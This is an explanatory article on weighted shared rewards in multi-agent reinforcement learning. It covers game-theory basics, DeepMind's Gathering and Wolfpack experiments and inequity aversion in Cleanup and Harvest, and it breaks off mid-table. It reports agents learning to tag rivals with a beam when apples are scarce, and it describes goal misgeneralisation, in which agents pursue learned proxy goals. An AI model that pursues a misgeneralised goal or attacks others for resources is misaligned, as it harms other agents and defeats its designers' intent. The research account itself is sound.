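# Cooperation and aggression among AI agents with partly shared objectives

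## How one agent's reward can include another's payoff

Multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which several programs, or agents, learn to act in the same environment. In some settings all the agents pursue one objective, while in others one agent can win only if another loses. Most interactions fall in between. *Multiagent Framework*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of two neighbouring shops whose owners may both want a clean street, compete for the same customers and not care how the other's shop is fitted out.

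A designer can also create such a middle position on purpose by training an agent to maximize its own payoff plus another agent's payoff multiplied by a weight, such as one half, one tenth or a negative number. Whether such agents cooperate, exploit one another or attack depends on the weights and on the game they are in. Describing this precisely requires some vocabulary, mostly from game theory.

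### Several learners at once

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as it can. A discount factor between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

When several agents learn at once, each improvement in one agent's policy changes the environment the others face, whereas a single learner's environment follows fixed rules. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem as non-stationarity. The crudest response is to ignore it, as independent learners do. They treat the other agents as part of the environment and don't reason about how those agents learn.

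The standard model of these interactions is the Markov game, which runs over many steps in a changing state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state once everyone has acted, and a function for each agent that gives its payoff at each step. Agents often see only part of the state. The simplest case is a matrix game, which has a single state. All agents choose at the same time, and a table lists the payoffs for each combination of actions.

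Here, an agent's payoff is what the game gives it, and its reward is what training pushes it to maximise. The two are the same when the agent cares only about itself, and much of the literature uses one word for both.

### Three small games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is the row agent's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
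|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have traditional names: temptation (4, for defecting on a cooperator), the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), the payoff for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff (0, for cooperating with a defector). Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give a rule that generates the whole table. Defecting earns an agent 1, and cooperating gives the other agent 3. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

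An action is dominant if it is best for an agent whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant for both agents. Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition, which a set of strategies meets if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation.

That tension makes the game a social dilemma. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines a two-agent social dilemma by four conditions. The payoff for mutual cooperation must be higher than the payoff for mutual defection, higher than the payoff for cooperating with a defector, and higher than the average of the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and being exploited. The fourth condition is a reason to defect, which can be greed or fear. Greed means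 that exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, and fear means that mutual defection gives a higher payoff than cooperating with a defector. Chicken involves only greed, and Stag Hunt only fear.

| | Both cooperate | Defect on a cooperator | Both defect | Cooperate with a defector | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Greed and fear |
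| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Fear |

Neither of the latter two games has a dominant action. In Chicken an agent does best to defect on a cooperator and to give way to a defector, so the equilibria have one of each. In Stag Hunt it does best to match the other agent, which makes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection equilibria. (Each game has a further equilibrium in which the agents randomise.)

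Social welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. The price of anarchy compares the best achievable welfare with the welfare of the worst equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, divide the first by the second, so 1 means no loss. For the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 6 divided by 2, or 3. For Stag Hunt it is 8 divided by 2, or 4, even though the best outcome there is already an equilibrium and the agents only have to trust each other. So the ratio measures how bad the worst equilibrium is, and is a poor guide to how hard the best outcome is to reach. It also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers it from 3 to about 1.2 without changing any incentive. Where agents minimise losses such as travel time, the ratio is inverted, so Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, divide the total loss in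 the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total loss.

Long games can have the same structure. Leibo and colleagues play policies they classify as cooperative or defecting against each other from the same starting state, and enter the average long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. If the table meets the four conditions, they call the Markov game a sequential social dilemma. Classifying the policies takes judgement because a policy can be more or less cooperative.

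### One number for regard

The simplest way to let one agent's reward include another's payoff is to add it in with a weight, w:

reward = own payoff + w × other's payoff

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses this formula with w ≥ 0 to model altruism in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At w = 0.5, the game above becomes the following.

| | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Reward at w = 0.5 |
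|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Defect on a cooperator | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooperate with a defector | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating now brings a reward of 4.5 and defecting 4. Against a defector, cooperating brings 2 and defecting 1.5. This makes cooperation the dominant action, as would any weight above one third. Cooperating still lowers the agent's own payoff by 1, but it raises the other agent's payoff by 3, which at half weight adds 1.5 to the agent's reward. The game's payoffs are unchanged, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, and measured in those payoffs the price of anarchy has dropped from 3 to 1.

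Each agent maximises social welfare when w, the weight on the other agent's payoff, is 1, and is purely self-interested when w is 0. A partly shared objective has a weight between those two. If w is negative, the agent is spiteful and will give up some of its own payoff to lower the other's. At w = −1 each agent's reward is its own payoff minus the other's, so the two rewards sum to zero and any game becomes purely competitive. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) treats altruism and spite as positive and negative values of one coefficient.

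Spite can create a harsher dilemma than the one in the payoffs. In Stag Hunt at w = −0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each agent, defecting on a cooperator 3, mutual defection 0.5, and cooperating with a defector −1.5. These rewards have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Stag Hunt contains no greed, yet a moderately spiteful agent defects even on a partner it knows will cooperate, because its reward rises as the partner's payoff falls.

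### The same idea written as a share

Willis and colleagues use another parameter, the self-interest share s. Each agent keeps the fraction s of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Its reward is then:

reward = s × own payoff + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' payoffs

Dividing the reward by s gives the weight formula again. With two agents, w = (1 − s)/s, so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to an agent keeping two thirds of its own payoff. The division rescales the rewards but doesn't change how actions compare.

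In a group of n agents that each keep a share s of their own payoff, the weight w that an agent gives to each other agent's payoff, relative to its own, is (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). This weight depends heavily on group size. If agents keep half of their payoffs, w is 1 in a pair but only 1/10 in a group of eleven. Setting s = 1/n makes w equal to 1 for any group size, and every agent then receives the average of all payoffs as an equal team reward.

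Other formulas are also used. Apt and Schäfer compare four and prove that each can be converted into the others by changing the coefficient and multiplying by a positive factor, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. For the last formula below, this holds for coefficients up to one half. The coefficients are not comparable across formulas, as a value of 0.5 with two agents shows.

| Reward, with coefficient a | Equivalent w when a = 0.5 |
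|---|---|
| own payoff + a × social welfare | 1/3 |
| (1 − a) × own payoff + a × average payoff | 1/3 |
| (1 − a) × own payoff + a × social welfare | 1/2 |
| (1 − a) × own payoff + a × other's payoff | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent with an "altruism of 0.5" would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting under the first two formulas, but would cooperate under the other two.

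### A matrix for many agents

An agent can give each neighbour's payoff a different weight. In general, the weights form a matrix in which each row shows how much one agent's reward depends on every agent's payoff, including its own. Here is an example for three agents.

| | Payoff of 1 | Payoff of 2 | Payoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward of 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of 3 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |

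Agents 1 and 2 are partial allies, so each one's reward includes half of the other's payoff. Agent 3's reward is reduced by a fifth of agent 2's payoff. If their payoffs are 3, 4 and 1, their rewards are 5, 5.5 and 0.2. One can also draw the matrix as a network with a weighted arrow for each non-zero entry. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) uses this approach, on the grounds that the usual ways of rewriting rewards work poorly for populations whose members have different preferences.

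Each row of the matrix lists the weights one agent puts on every agent's payoff. Pure self-interest is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Equal team reward has 1/n in every cell, where n is the number of agents. A negative weight on another agent's payoff represents spite. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) rescales each row to sum to 1, which doesn't change the agent's choices. The paper also distinguishes hard teams, whose members share rewards completely, from soft teams, whose members may give a teammate's payoff more or less weight than their own.

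Each column shows how much of one agent's payoff goes into each agent's reward. If every column sums to 1, the total reward equals the game's total payoff. Gemp and colleagues require this, and they also rule out negative entries so that agents do not gain incentives directly opposed to each other. They and Willis and colleagues use a row for each agent whose payoff is shared, so their rows are the columns here.

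When all the rows are the same, or positive multiples of one another, the agents have an aggregated objective, meaning that they all maximise the same weighted sum of payoffs. The weights can be unequal. For example, three agents might all maximise 0.6 times the first agent's payoff plus 0.3 times the second's plus 0.1 times the third's. They would then rank all outcomes the same way, however poorly the third agent does.

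Giving all agents the same reward removes any conflict of interest between them. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that this also leaves nothing interesting to study about cooperation, since "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays". But agents with identical interests can still fail to coordinate. Willis and colleagues describe a game that pays two agents 1 each if they pick the same action and nothing otherwise. Without a signal, they may still pick different actions. A shared reward also makes learning harder because, as Du and colleagues point out, it does not reveal whose action earned it, so an unhelpful agent can get the same credit as a useful one.

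### Transfers, training rewards and learned objectives

The phrase "gives another's payoff a weight of 0.5" can describe three different situations, and arguments about sharing often conflate them.

The agents may actually transfer payoffs to each other. Suppose two agents agree that each will keep two thirds of its own payoff and give the other agent the rest, and then one defects. The defector receives 4 from the game, hands over 1.33 and keeps 2.67. Willis and colleagues have this kind of transfer in mind, and they say it requires a currency that all the agents value equally and some way to make the agreement binding. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) uses a market to reach a similar arrangement. Agents start with 100% of their own rewards and may trade shares until each holds an equal share of everyone's, at which point individual and common interests could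 align.

Alternatively, a designer can write the weight into training. The game still pays 4 to the defector, who keeps all of it, and 0 to the victim. But the training program gives the victim a reward of 2, half of the defector's gain, so the two rewards total 6 although the game paid out only 4. Willis and colleagues object that such schemes often leave unexplained where the additional reward comes from, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to accept them. This objection matters when the agents belong to different owners, but much less when one developer trains them all, because the developer can set the weight in code without anyone's consent. Since the added reward is not part of what the game pays, success should be measured by payoffs. Two agents with a weight of 0.5 that each earn 3 in the game receive rewards of 4.5 each. Baker goes further and tests agents with the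 sharing switched off, to see how they behave in the original game.

A trained agent may end up pursuing a different objective from the one its reward was meant to teach. Training selects for behaviour that earns reward in the training environment, and more than one objective can produce the same behaviour there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. If the agent then competently pursues the wrong objective under new conditions, the result is goal misgeneralisation. In a well-known example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The report distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user sets is a poor stand-in for the one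 intended. Choosing a bad weight for another agent's payoff is therefore misspecification, while misgeneralisation can happen even with a well-chosen weight if the agent learns a different one.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates this ambiguity. An agent that learns there with w = 0.5 will cooperate, as will one with w = 1 and one that has no regard for others but has learned a habit of choosing the first action. No amount of training on the original game would separate the first two agents, but a new choice could. If each can give up 1 so that the other agent gains 1.5, the agent with w = 0.5 values that gain at 0.75 and should refuse, while the agent with w = 1 values it at 1.5 and should accept.

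There is little direct evidence of this happening to weights on other agents' payoffs. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the nearest case, in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a red expert bot that it could follow. When an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed it, and kept following despite signs of negative reward. The agent had learned to follow a companion, an objective that involves another agent but not a weight on that agent's payoff. Changing the training method may help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that, in grid worlds, training to minimise worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) was more robust than the usual practice of maximising average reward over randomised environments.

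### Defection is not always an attack

Defection is the selfish action in a social dilemma. Aggression is an action that directly harms another agent or shuts it out of the game. Leibo and colleagues built one game in which defecting is aggressive and another in which it is not. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while after two hits. Defecting agents fire it often. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and the defecting policy is to catch it alone. The lone wolf forgoes a joint catch but does nothing to the other wolf.

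Both games can yield the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the table alone doesn't show whether a defector has attacked anyone. An attack also doesn't imply spite. In Gathering, firing the beam earns no payoff, and the agents that learned to fire it gave no weight to each other's payoffs, so the only thing they could gain by firing was apples.

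## Learning to attack and learning to hunt together

Leibo and colleagues introduced the games Gathering and Wolfpack in February 2017 to study dilemmas in which an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect, as well as when to do each. In a matrix game, an agent doesn't have to learn how to defect, because defection is a single move. Du and colleagues credit the paper with extending the social dilemma to behaviour that unfolds over space and time. Every agent in the paper gave zero weight to the other's payoff, and only the game and the learner varied, so the results are a baseline for how purely selfish agents behave.

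### The rules of Gathering and Wolfpack

Both games run on a grid, in episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent sees a window of 16 by 21 squares and has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still.

In Gathering, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead. A rival hit twice is "tagged" and leaves the game for a fixed number of steps. Tagging itself does not change either agent's payoff.

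In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance of the prey, the capture radius, receives a payoff. Each wolf gets more from a joint capture than from a solitary one, on the premise that two wolves can defend the carcass from scavengers. The partner's payoff comes from the rules of the game, and neither wolf's reward gives any weight to the other's payoff. Even a purely selfish wolf has reason to want a partner nearby, because its own payoff is then higher.

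Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the discounted total payoff that will follow each possible action. The agent chose the action with the highest estimate, except when it moved at random. The share of random moves fell from all to one in ten during training. Leibo told Bloomberg, in a report that TechCentral ran as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intentions. This also limits reciprocity, because an agent that sees only the present can't reward or punish a rival for something it did fifty steps earlier.

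### Scarce apples and shared prey

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent was removed from the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps at each setting and measured aggression as the number of beam shots, adjusted for the time both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal was long, and less so when apples were plentiful and removal was short. These differences appeared early in training. Where the shooting rate changed later, it almost always rose.

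Longer removal times led to more conflict. Leibo and colleagues call this setting the "conflict cost", but the victim bears that cost, and a longer removal gives the attacker more time alone with the apples.

To deter attacks, the weight an agent puts on the other agent's payoff would probably have to be larger where apples are scarcer. Suppose a tagged agent would have collected 10 apples during its absence. If apples grow back slowly, the attacker might pick up 9 of them. With weight w, it gains 9 and loses 10w in reward, so attacking raises its reward only if w is below 0.9. If apples are plentiful, the attacker is already collecting about as fast as it can and may pick up only 1 of the 10, so attacking lowers its reward if w is above 0.1. Leibo and colleagues did not test this, and the calculation ignores retaliation and the time spent aiming.

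In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures and a wider capture radius both led to more joint hunting, measured as the average number of wolves present at each capture. The wolves learned two ways to do this. Sometimes they met first and then went after the prey together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

When Leibo and colleagues condensed the learned policies into two-by-two payoff tables, most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Agents had an incentive to attack out of greed, because an agent that removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. They also had an incentive to attack out of fear, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents take turns tagging each other and each get some. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken, or Stag Hunts, depending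 on the settings.

Leibo and colleagues then changed the learners themselves.

| Change | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Less discounting of later payoffs | More aggression | More lone captures |
| Ten times as much stored experience to learn from | Less aggression | More joint hunting |
| Larger neural network | More aggression | More joint hunting |

Patient agents fired the beam more often in Gathering, probably because the benefit of tagging a rival comes later, when the agent can collect apples while the rival is out of the game. Even patient agents stayed peaceful when apples were very plentiful, since one agent could not collect them all. Agents that stored more experience got more practice against each other's behaviour. In Gathering, this practice favoured dodging the beam over aiming it, and in Wolfpack it helped the wolves coordinate.

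### Why network size cut both ways

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to the larger networks being better able to learn the harder behaviour, which is attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack. Collecting apples peacefully requires almost no attention to the other agent, whereas an attacker has to track a moving rival, line up with it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can ignore its partner while chasing the prey, but joint hunters have to arrive together.

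This explanation fits the results well, but Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes and did not test it directly, for example by making the beam easier to aim. The payoff table also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn, so the same change in the agents can have opposite effects in two games with the same table.

In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary of the work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote that greater capacity "may yield either more or less cooperation", depending on the situation. Some press coverage gave a simpler account. ScienceAlert's *Google Deep Mind has learned to become highly aggressive in stressful situations* wrongly reported that sabotage and aggression set in only when the team tested more complex versions of the system. The first Gathering experiment used the same default network throughout and still produced aggressive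 agents when apples were scarce. The article also described Wolfpack without mentioning that larger networks cooperated more there. Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* opened by linking intelligence to aggression but reported the Wolfpack result further down. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* was more careful and explained that low-capacity agents fell back on picking apples because aiming is complicated.

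The opposite reaction was that the experiments showed nothing. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, argued that anyone who doesn't want agents to shoot shouldn't give them guns. The designers did supply the beam, but they supplied it to every agent, and agents with plenty of apples used it less. The experiments are informative because they show when agents fire, which a designer who leaves a harmful action available would want to know.

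Later work with language models doesn't support a simple rule either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models from 2025 in groups of ten copies of the same model. It found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its group's performance (r = 0.16), though with eight models a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, and the more capable o3 only 17%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) did find a pattern in public-goods games, where each agent decides how much to contribute to a common pot. Models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation, while conventional models did better. The reasoning models failed by free-riding, which is defection rather than aggression.

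### How a weight selects between equilibria

Leibo and colleagues changed almost everything except whether agents were rewarded for each other's payoffs. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) tested that change in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. They imagined a designer who controls one agent and has to send it into an unfamiliar game with selfish learners, and asked whether the agent could earn more for itself if its reward included its partner's payoff.

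They chose games like Stag Hunt, where the best outcome is already an equilibrium but selfish learners often miss it. Du and colleagues describe this problem as a general feature of games with mixed motives, which tend to have many poor equilibria. In one version, agents who hunt stag together get 4 each, an agent who hunts stag alone gets 0, and an agent who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. As in the earlier Stag Hunt, the equilibria are for both agents to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare.

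Suppose an agent believes that its partner will hunt stag with probability p. If its weight on the partner's payoff is w, its expected rewards are:

stag: p × 4(1 + w) + (1 − p) × 3w

hare: p × 3 + (1 − p) × (3 + 3w)

The term 3w(1 − p) appears in both lines. A partner that hunts hare gets 3 regardless, so caring about it makes no difference to the choice. After cancelling, stag is at least as good as hare when 4p(1 + w) ≥ 3, or

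p ≥ 3 / (4(1 + w))

| Weight w | Lowest p at which the agent hunts stag |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 |

A selfish agent needs to be 75% sure that its partner will hunt stag before it does the same. An agent that gives its partner's reward a weight of 1 needs to be only 37.5% sure, because a partner hunting stag would lose 4 if the agent didn't join in, and that loss now counts in the agent's own reward. At a weight of −0.25, the agent is indifferent between stag and hare even when it is certain that its partner will hunt stag, and at any lower weight it always hunts hare.

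Peysakhovich and Lerer use these thresholds to explain which equilibrium learning reaches. In their model, each agent acts on its current belief, then adjusts that belief toward what its partner did. If both agents start above their thresholds, both hunt stag, and seeing the other do so makes each more confident. If both start below, the same process leads both to hunt hare. The set of starting points that leads to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Raising w enlarges the basin of the stag equilibrium without changing the payoffs.

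When one agent starts above its threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on which changes course first. Suppose both begin with a belief of 0.65 and, after each round, move it a tenth of the way towards what they just saw. Two selfish agents would always hunt hare. But if one of them has a weight of 1, it hunts stag alone for four rounds. By then its belief has dropped to about 0.43, still above its threshold of 0.375, while its selfish partner's belief has risen to 0.77, above the partner's threshold of 0.75. From the fifth round on, both hunt stag.

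The caring agent gets 0 instead of 3 in each of the four rounds, which lowers its own payoff by 12. Joint hunting then gives it 1 more per round than hunting hare, so it breaks even after 12 rounds of joint hunting and is ahead from then on. The selfish partner gains from the first round of joint hunting and has no earlier loss to recover.

One caring agent isn't always enough to get both agents hunting stag. If both beliefs start at 0.5, the caring agent stops hunting stag after three rounds, before its partner has started, and both end up hunting hare. If both agents had a weight of 1, a belief of 0.5 would be enough for them to hunt stag from the first round.

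Peysakhovich and Lerer prove the general result for any game in which hunting together pays h, hunting alone pays g, not hunting while the other hunts pays c, and neither hunting pays m, with h > c ≥ m > g. They write the reward as (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff, so that α = w/(1 + w). The threshold is then

p* = ((m − g) − α(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c)

This falls as α rises and reaches zero at α = (m − g)/(c − g), where hunting is at least as good as not hunting whatever the partner does. In the 4, 0, 3 game, that happens at α = 1, when the agent ignores its own payoff completely. In the Stag Hunt introduced earlier, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it happens at α = 1/3, or w = 0.5. Any weight above that makes hunting dominant for the caring agent. A selfish partner that learns to expect the caring agent to hunt will hunt too, since it gets 4 for hunting and 3 for not hunting.

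Risk aversion, as well as regard for a partner, can decide which equilibrium agents reach. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied how risk-averse the learners were in a Stag Hunt played over many steps. The least risk-averse pairs settled on stag, with combined returns near 60, and the most risk-averse settled on hare, with returns near 20. However, when the researchers disturbed the partner's behaviour, hare hunters kept most of their returns while stag hunters lost much of theirs. An agent that hunts stag because it cares about its partner is exposed to the same losses.

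Information about the partner also affects whether models cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave language models a score for how similar their partner was to them. The models hunted stag at high rates without a score, and low scores made them more cautious. Claude hunted stag less often with scores below 80% than with no score, but still at least half the time. The score did not change the payoffs, so it probably affected the models' choices by changing what they expected their partner to do.

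### From matrix games to pixels

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the idea in a matrix game where each agent got a reward of 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging. They varied the reward for hunting alone and gave each agent a weight of either 0 (selfish) or 1 (caring) on its partner's reward. The agents learned by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely when they have led to higher rewards. Selfish pairs did poorly, and did worse as the penalty for hunting alone grew. Making one agent caring helped almost as much as making both caring, though neither guaranteed a good outcome. The threshold formula may explain why some pairs still failed. If the reward for hunting alone is −8, a selfish agent must believe its partner will hunt with a probability of at least 0.9 before hunting is worthwhile. A weight of 1 lowers that threshold to 0.45, so a pair whose agents start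 out doubting that the other will hunt can still end up foraging.

Groups of five were harder to get to hunt together. Each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours in a network. In a star, where four agents connect only to a central one, making just the central agent caring greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. In a network where every agent played every other, a single caring agent had little influence. This is expected, because each selfish agent in the star plays only the caring one, while in the full network it also plays three selfish ones.

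In another group game, called weak-link, caring failed even when all five agents did it. Each agent chooses a level of effort, which reduces its own reward, and the group's success depends on the lowest effort. Agents have to trust each other a great deal, because even if each of an agent's four partners makes a full effort with probability 0.9, all four do so only about 66% of the time.

The next experiments used four games that agents had to learn from images, three of them played on a 5-by-5 grid. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018), a two-page conference version with the same title, compares pairs with zero, one or two caring agents and scores each pair by the payoff of the designer's own agent.

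- In Markov Stag Hunt, a plant pays 1. The stag pays 5 each if both agents step on it together, and injures an agent that does so alone. It moves towards whichever agent is closest.
- In Harvest (not the better-known game of that name, in which a group shares a stock of apples), a young plant pays 1 to the agent that picks it. A mature plant pays 2 to both agents, but only if neither has picked it too early.
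- In Escalation, the agents earn 1 each for every marked square they step on together. If one leaves the path, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak, and the game ends.

The fourth, Escalation Pong, applies the same principle to the Atari game. Both players earn 1 point for each hit, and when one misses the ball, the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of the rally.

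Caring improved coordination in all four games, but having only one caring agent helped in Harvest and made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer trace this to what happens early in training, when agents move almost at random. In Harvest, such agents often pick a mature plant by accident, and if one agent learns to wait, the other can easily learn it too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag is usually next to the agent it is chasing. That agent, even if it is caring, tends to bump into the stag alone, get hurt and learn to stay away. When the researchers made the stag run away instead, agents never learned to hunt it, because they almost never stepped on it at the same moment. Caring can make an agent value a joint catch, but the agent still has to experience some joint catches to learn from them. When they varied network size, Leibo and colleagues similarly found that how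 hard a behaviour is to discover matters as well as how much reward it brings.

### Why the same weight fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Stag Hunt, the caring agent succeeds by changing what its selfish partner expects. Once the partner believes that the other agent will hunt, hunting is the partner's best choice too. Changing expectations does not work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is dominant, so a selfish agent does better by defecting even when it is certain that the other will cooperate.

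The caring agent doesn't learn to avoid this, either. With a weight of 1 and the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with a defector gives it a reward of 0 + 4 = 4, whereas defecting would give it 1 + 1 = 2. So it keeps cooperating and earns nothing, while its partner earns 4 every round. Social welfare is 4 instead of the 2 under mutual defection, but the caring agent's own payoff has fallen from 1 to 0, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma this loss is permanent. In the stag game, the same agent's losses are temporary. Hunting stag alone gives it a reward of 0 + 3 = 3 and switching to hare gives it 3 + 3 = 6, so it eventually switches if its partner never comes.

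Two caring agents would cooperate, but a designer who controls only one agent can't make the other one care, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a caring agent may be exploited in a social dilemma. They recommend looking at agents that cooperate only if their partner does. They also note that selfishness works better in a Stag Hunt if the partner is too slow or too rigid to learn to hunt. Adding another agent's payoff, they write, can also make the reward noisier and slow learning.

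Very large weights can be harmful too. With a weight of at most 1, an agent accepts a loss only if its partner gains more than the agent gives up, so the sacrifice always raises social welfare. With a weight above 1, an agent may give up more than its partner gains. For example, an agent with a weight of 3 would give up 2 so that its partner could gain 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore tested only selfish agents and agents that valued both payoffs equally.

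## Guilt, envy and concern for others in shared-resource games

Researchers have also trained agents that weigh another agent's payoff differently depending on who is earning more, instead of giving it a fixed weight. Much of this work uses Cleanup and Harvest, two games in which a group shares a supply of apples. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues used both games to test whether something like guilt or envy would make learning agents cooperate.

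### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Both games place five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees a 15-by-15-square window and receives a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river some distance away. They grow more slowly as waste spreads in the river, and stop growing when it reaches its maximum of 40% coverage. Every episode starts in that state, so no agent can earn any reward until one leaves the orchard to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, and the agents who stay in the orchard can collect the apples it produces. This is a public goods dilemma, in which each agent earns more if the others do the cleaning.

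Harvest is a commons dilemma in which agents have to limit how many apples they take. An apple regrows only if other apples remain within two squares, and it regrows faster if there are more of them.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

An agent that picks the last apple in an area gets an immediate reward of 1, but no more apples grow there until the next episode. If the agent leaves the apple, another agent may take it.

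In both games an agent can also fire a beam that penalizes another agent. A hit lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. An earlier commons game by Perolat and colleagues (2017) used a beam that put the target out of play for a time, as in Gathering. Here, a penalized rival carries on collecting, so a selfish agent has little reason to penalize anyone. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) found that selfish agents penalized each other constantly early in training and quickly learned to stop. They still failed to keep the river clean or hold back from picking apples.

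Hughes and colleagues tested whether Harvest and Cleanup are social dilemmas when five agents play. A two-by-two payoff table can't show this, so they compared what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of cooperators among the other four. They made some agents cooperate reliably in Harvest by stopping them from picking apples in sparse areas, and made some defect reliably in Cleanup by removing their ability to clean. Both games met the conditions for a social dilemma.

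### Guilt and envy as penalties

The reward formula comes from a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people often reject unequal outcomes. For agent i in a group of n, it is:

reward of i = payoff of i − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(payoff of j − payoff of i, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(payoff of i − payoff of j, 0)

Each sum runs over all the other agents j. The first penalty grows as others get further ahead of agent i, and the second grows as agent i gets further ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues compare the first to envy and the second to guilt. They tried a range of values and got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt.

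With two agents, each penalty is equivalent to a weight on the other agent's payoff that applies only when the agent is ahead (guilt) or behind (envy). The guilt penalty alone gives a weight of β/(1 − β), or about 0.05, which makes an agent mildly altruistic when it is ahead. The envy penalty alone gives a weight of −α/(1 + α), or about −0.83, which makes an agent strongly spiteful when it is behind.

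A guilt weight of just 0.05 can matter in a long game because the penalty repeats. Agents rarely collect apples on the same step, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of recent payoffs that fade over time. A single apple stays in the total for many steps and adds a small guilt penalty at each one. If the total faded by 5% per step, one apple would count about 20 times over, and its penalties would add up to about 1, the value of the apple. This repetition also strengthens envy.

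The two penalties worked in different games.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents have the guilt penalty | Large improvement | Small improvement |
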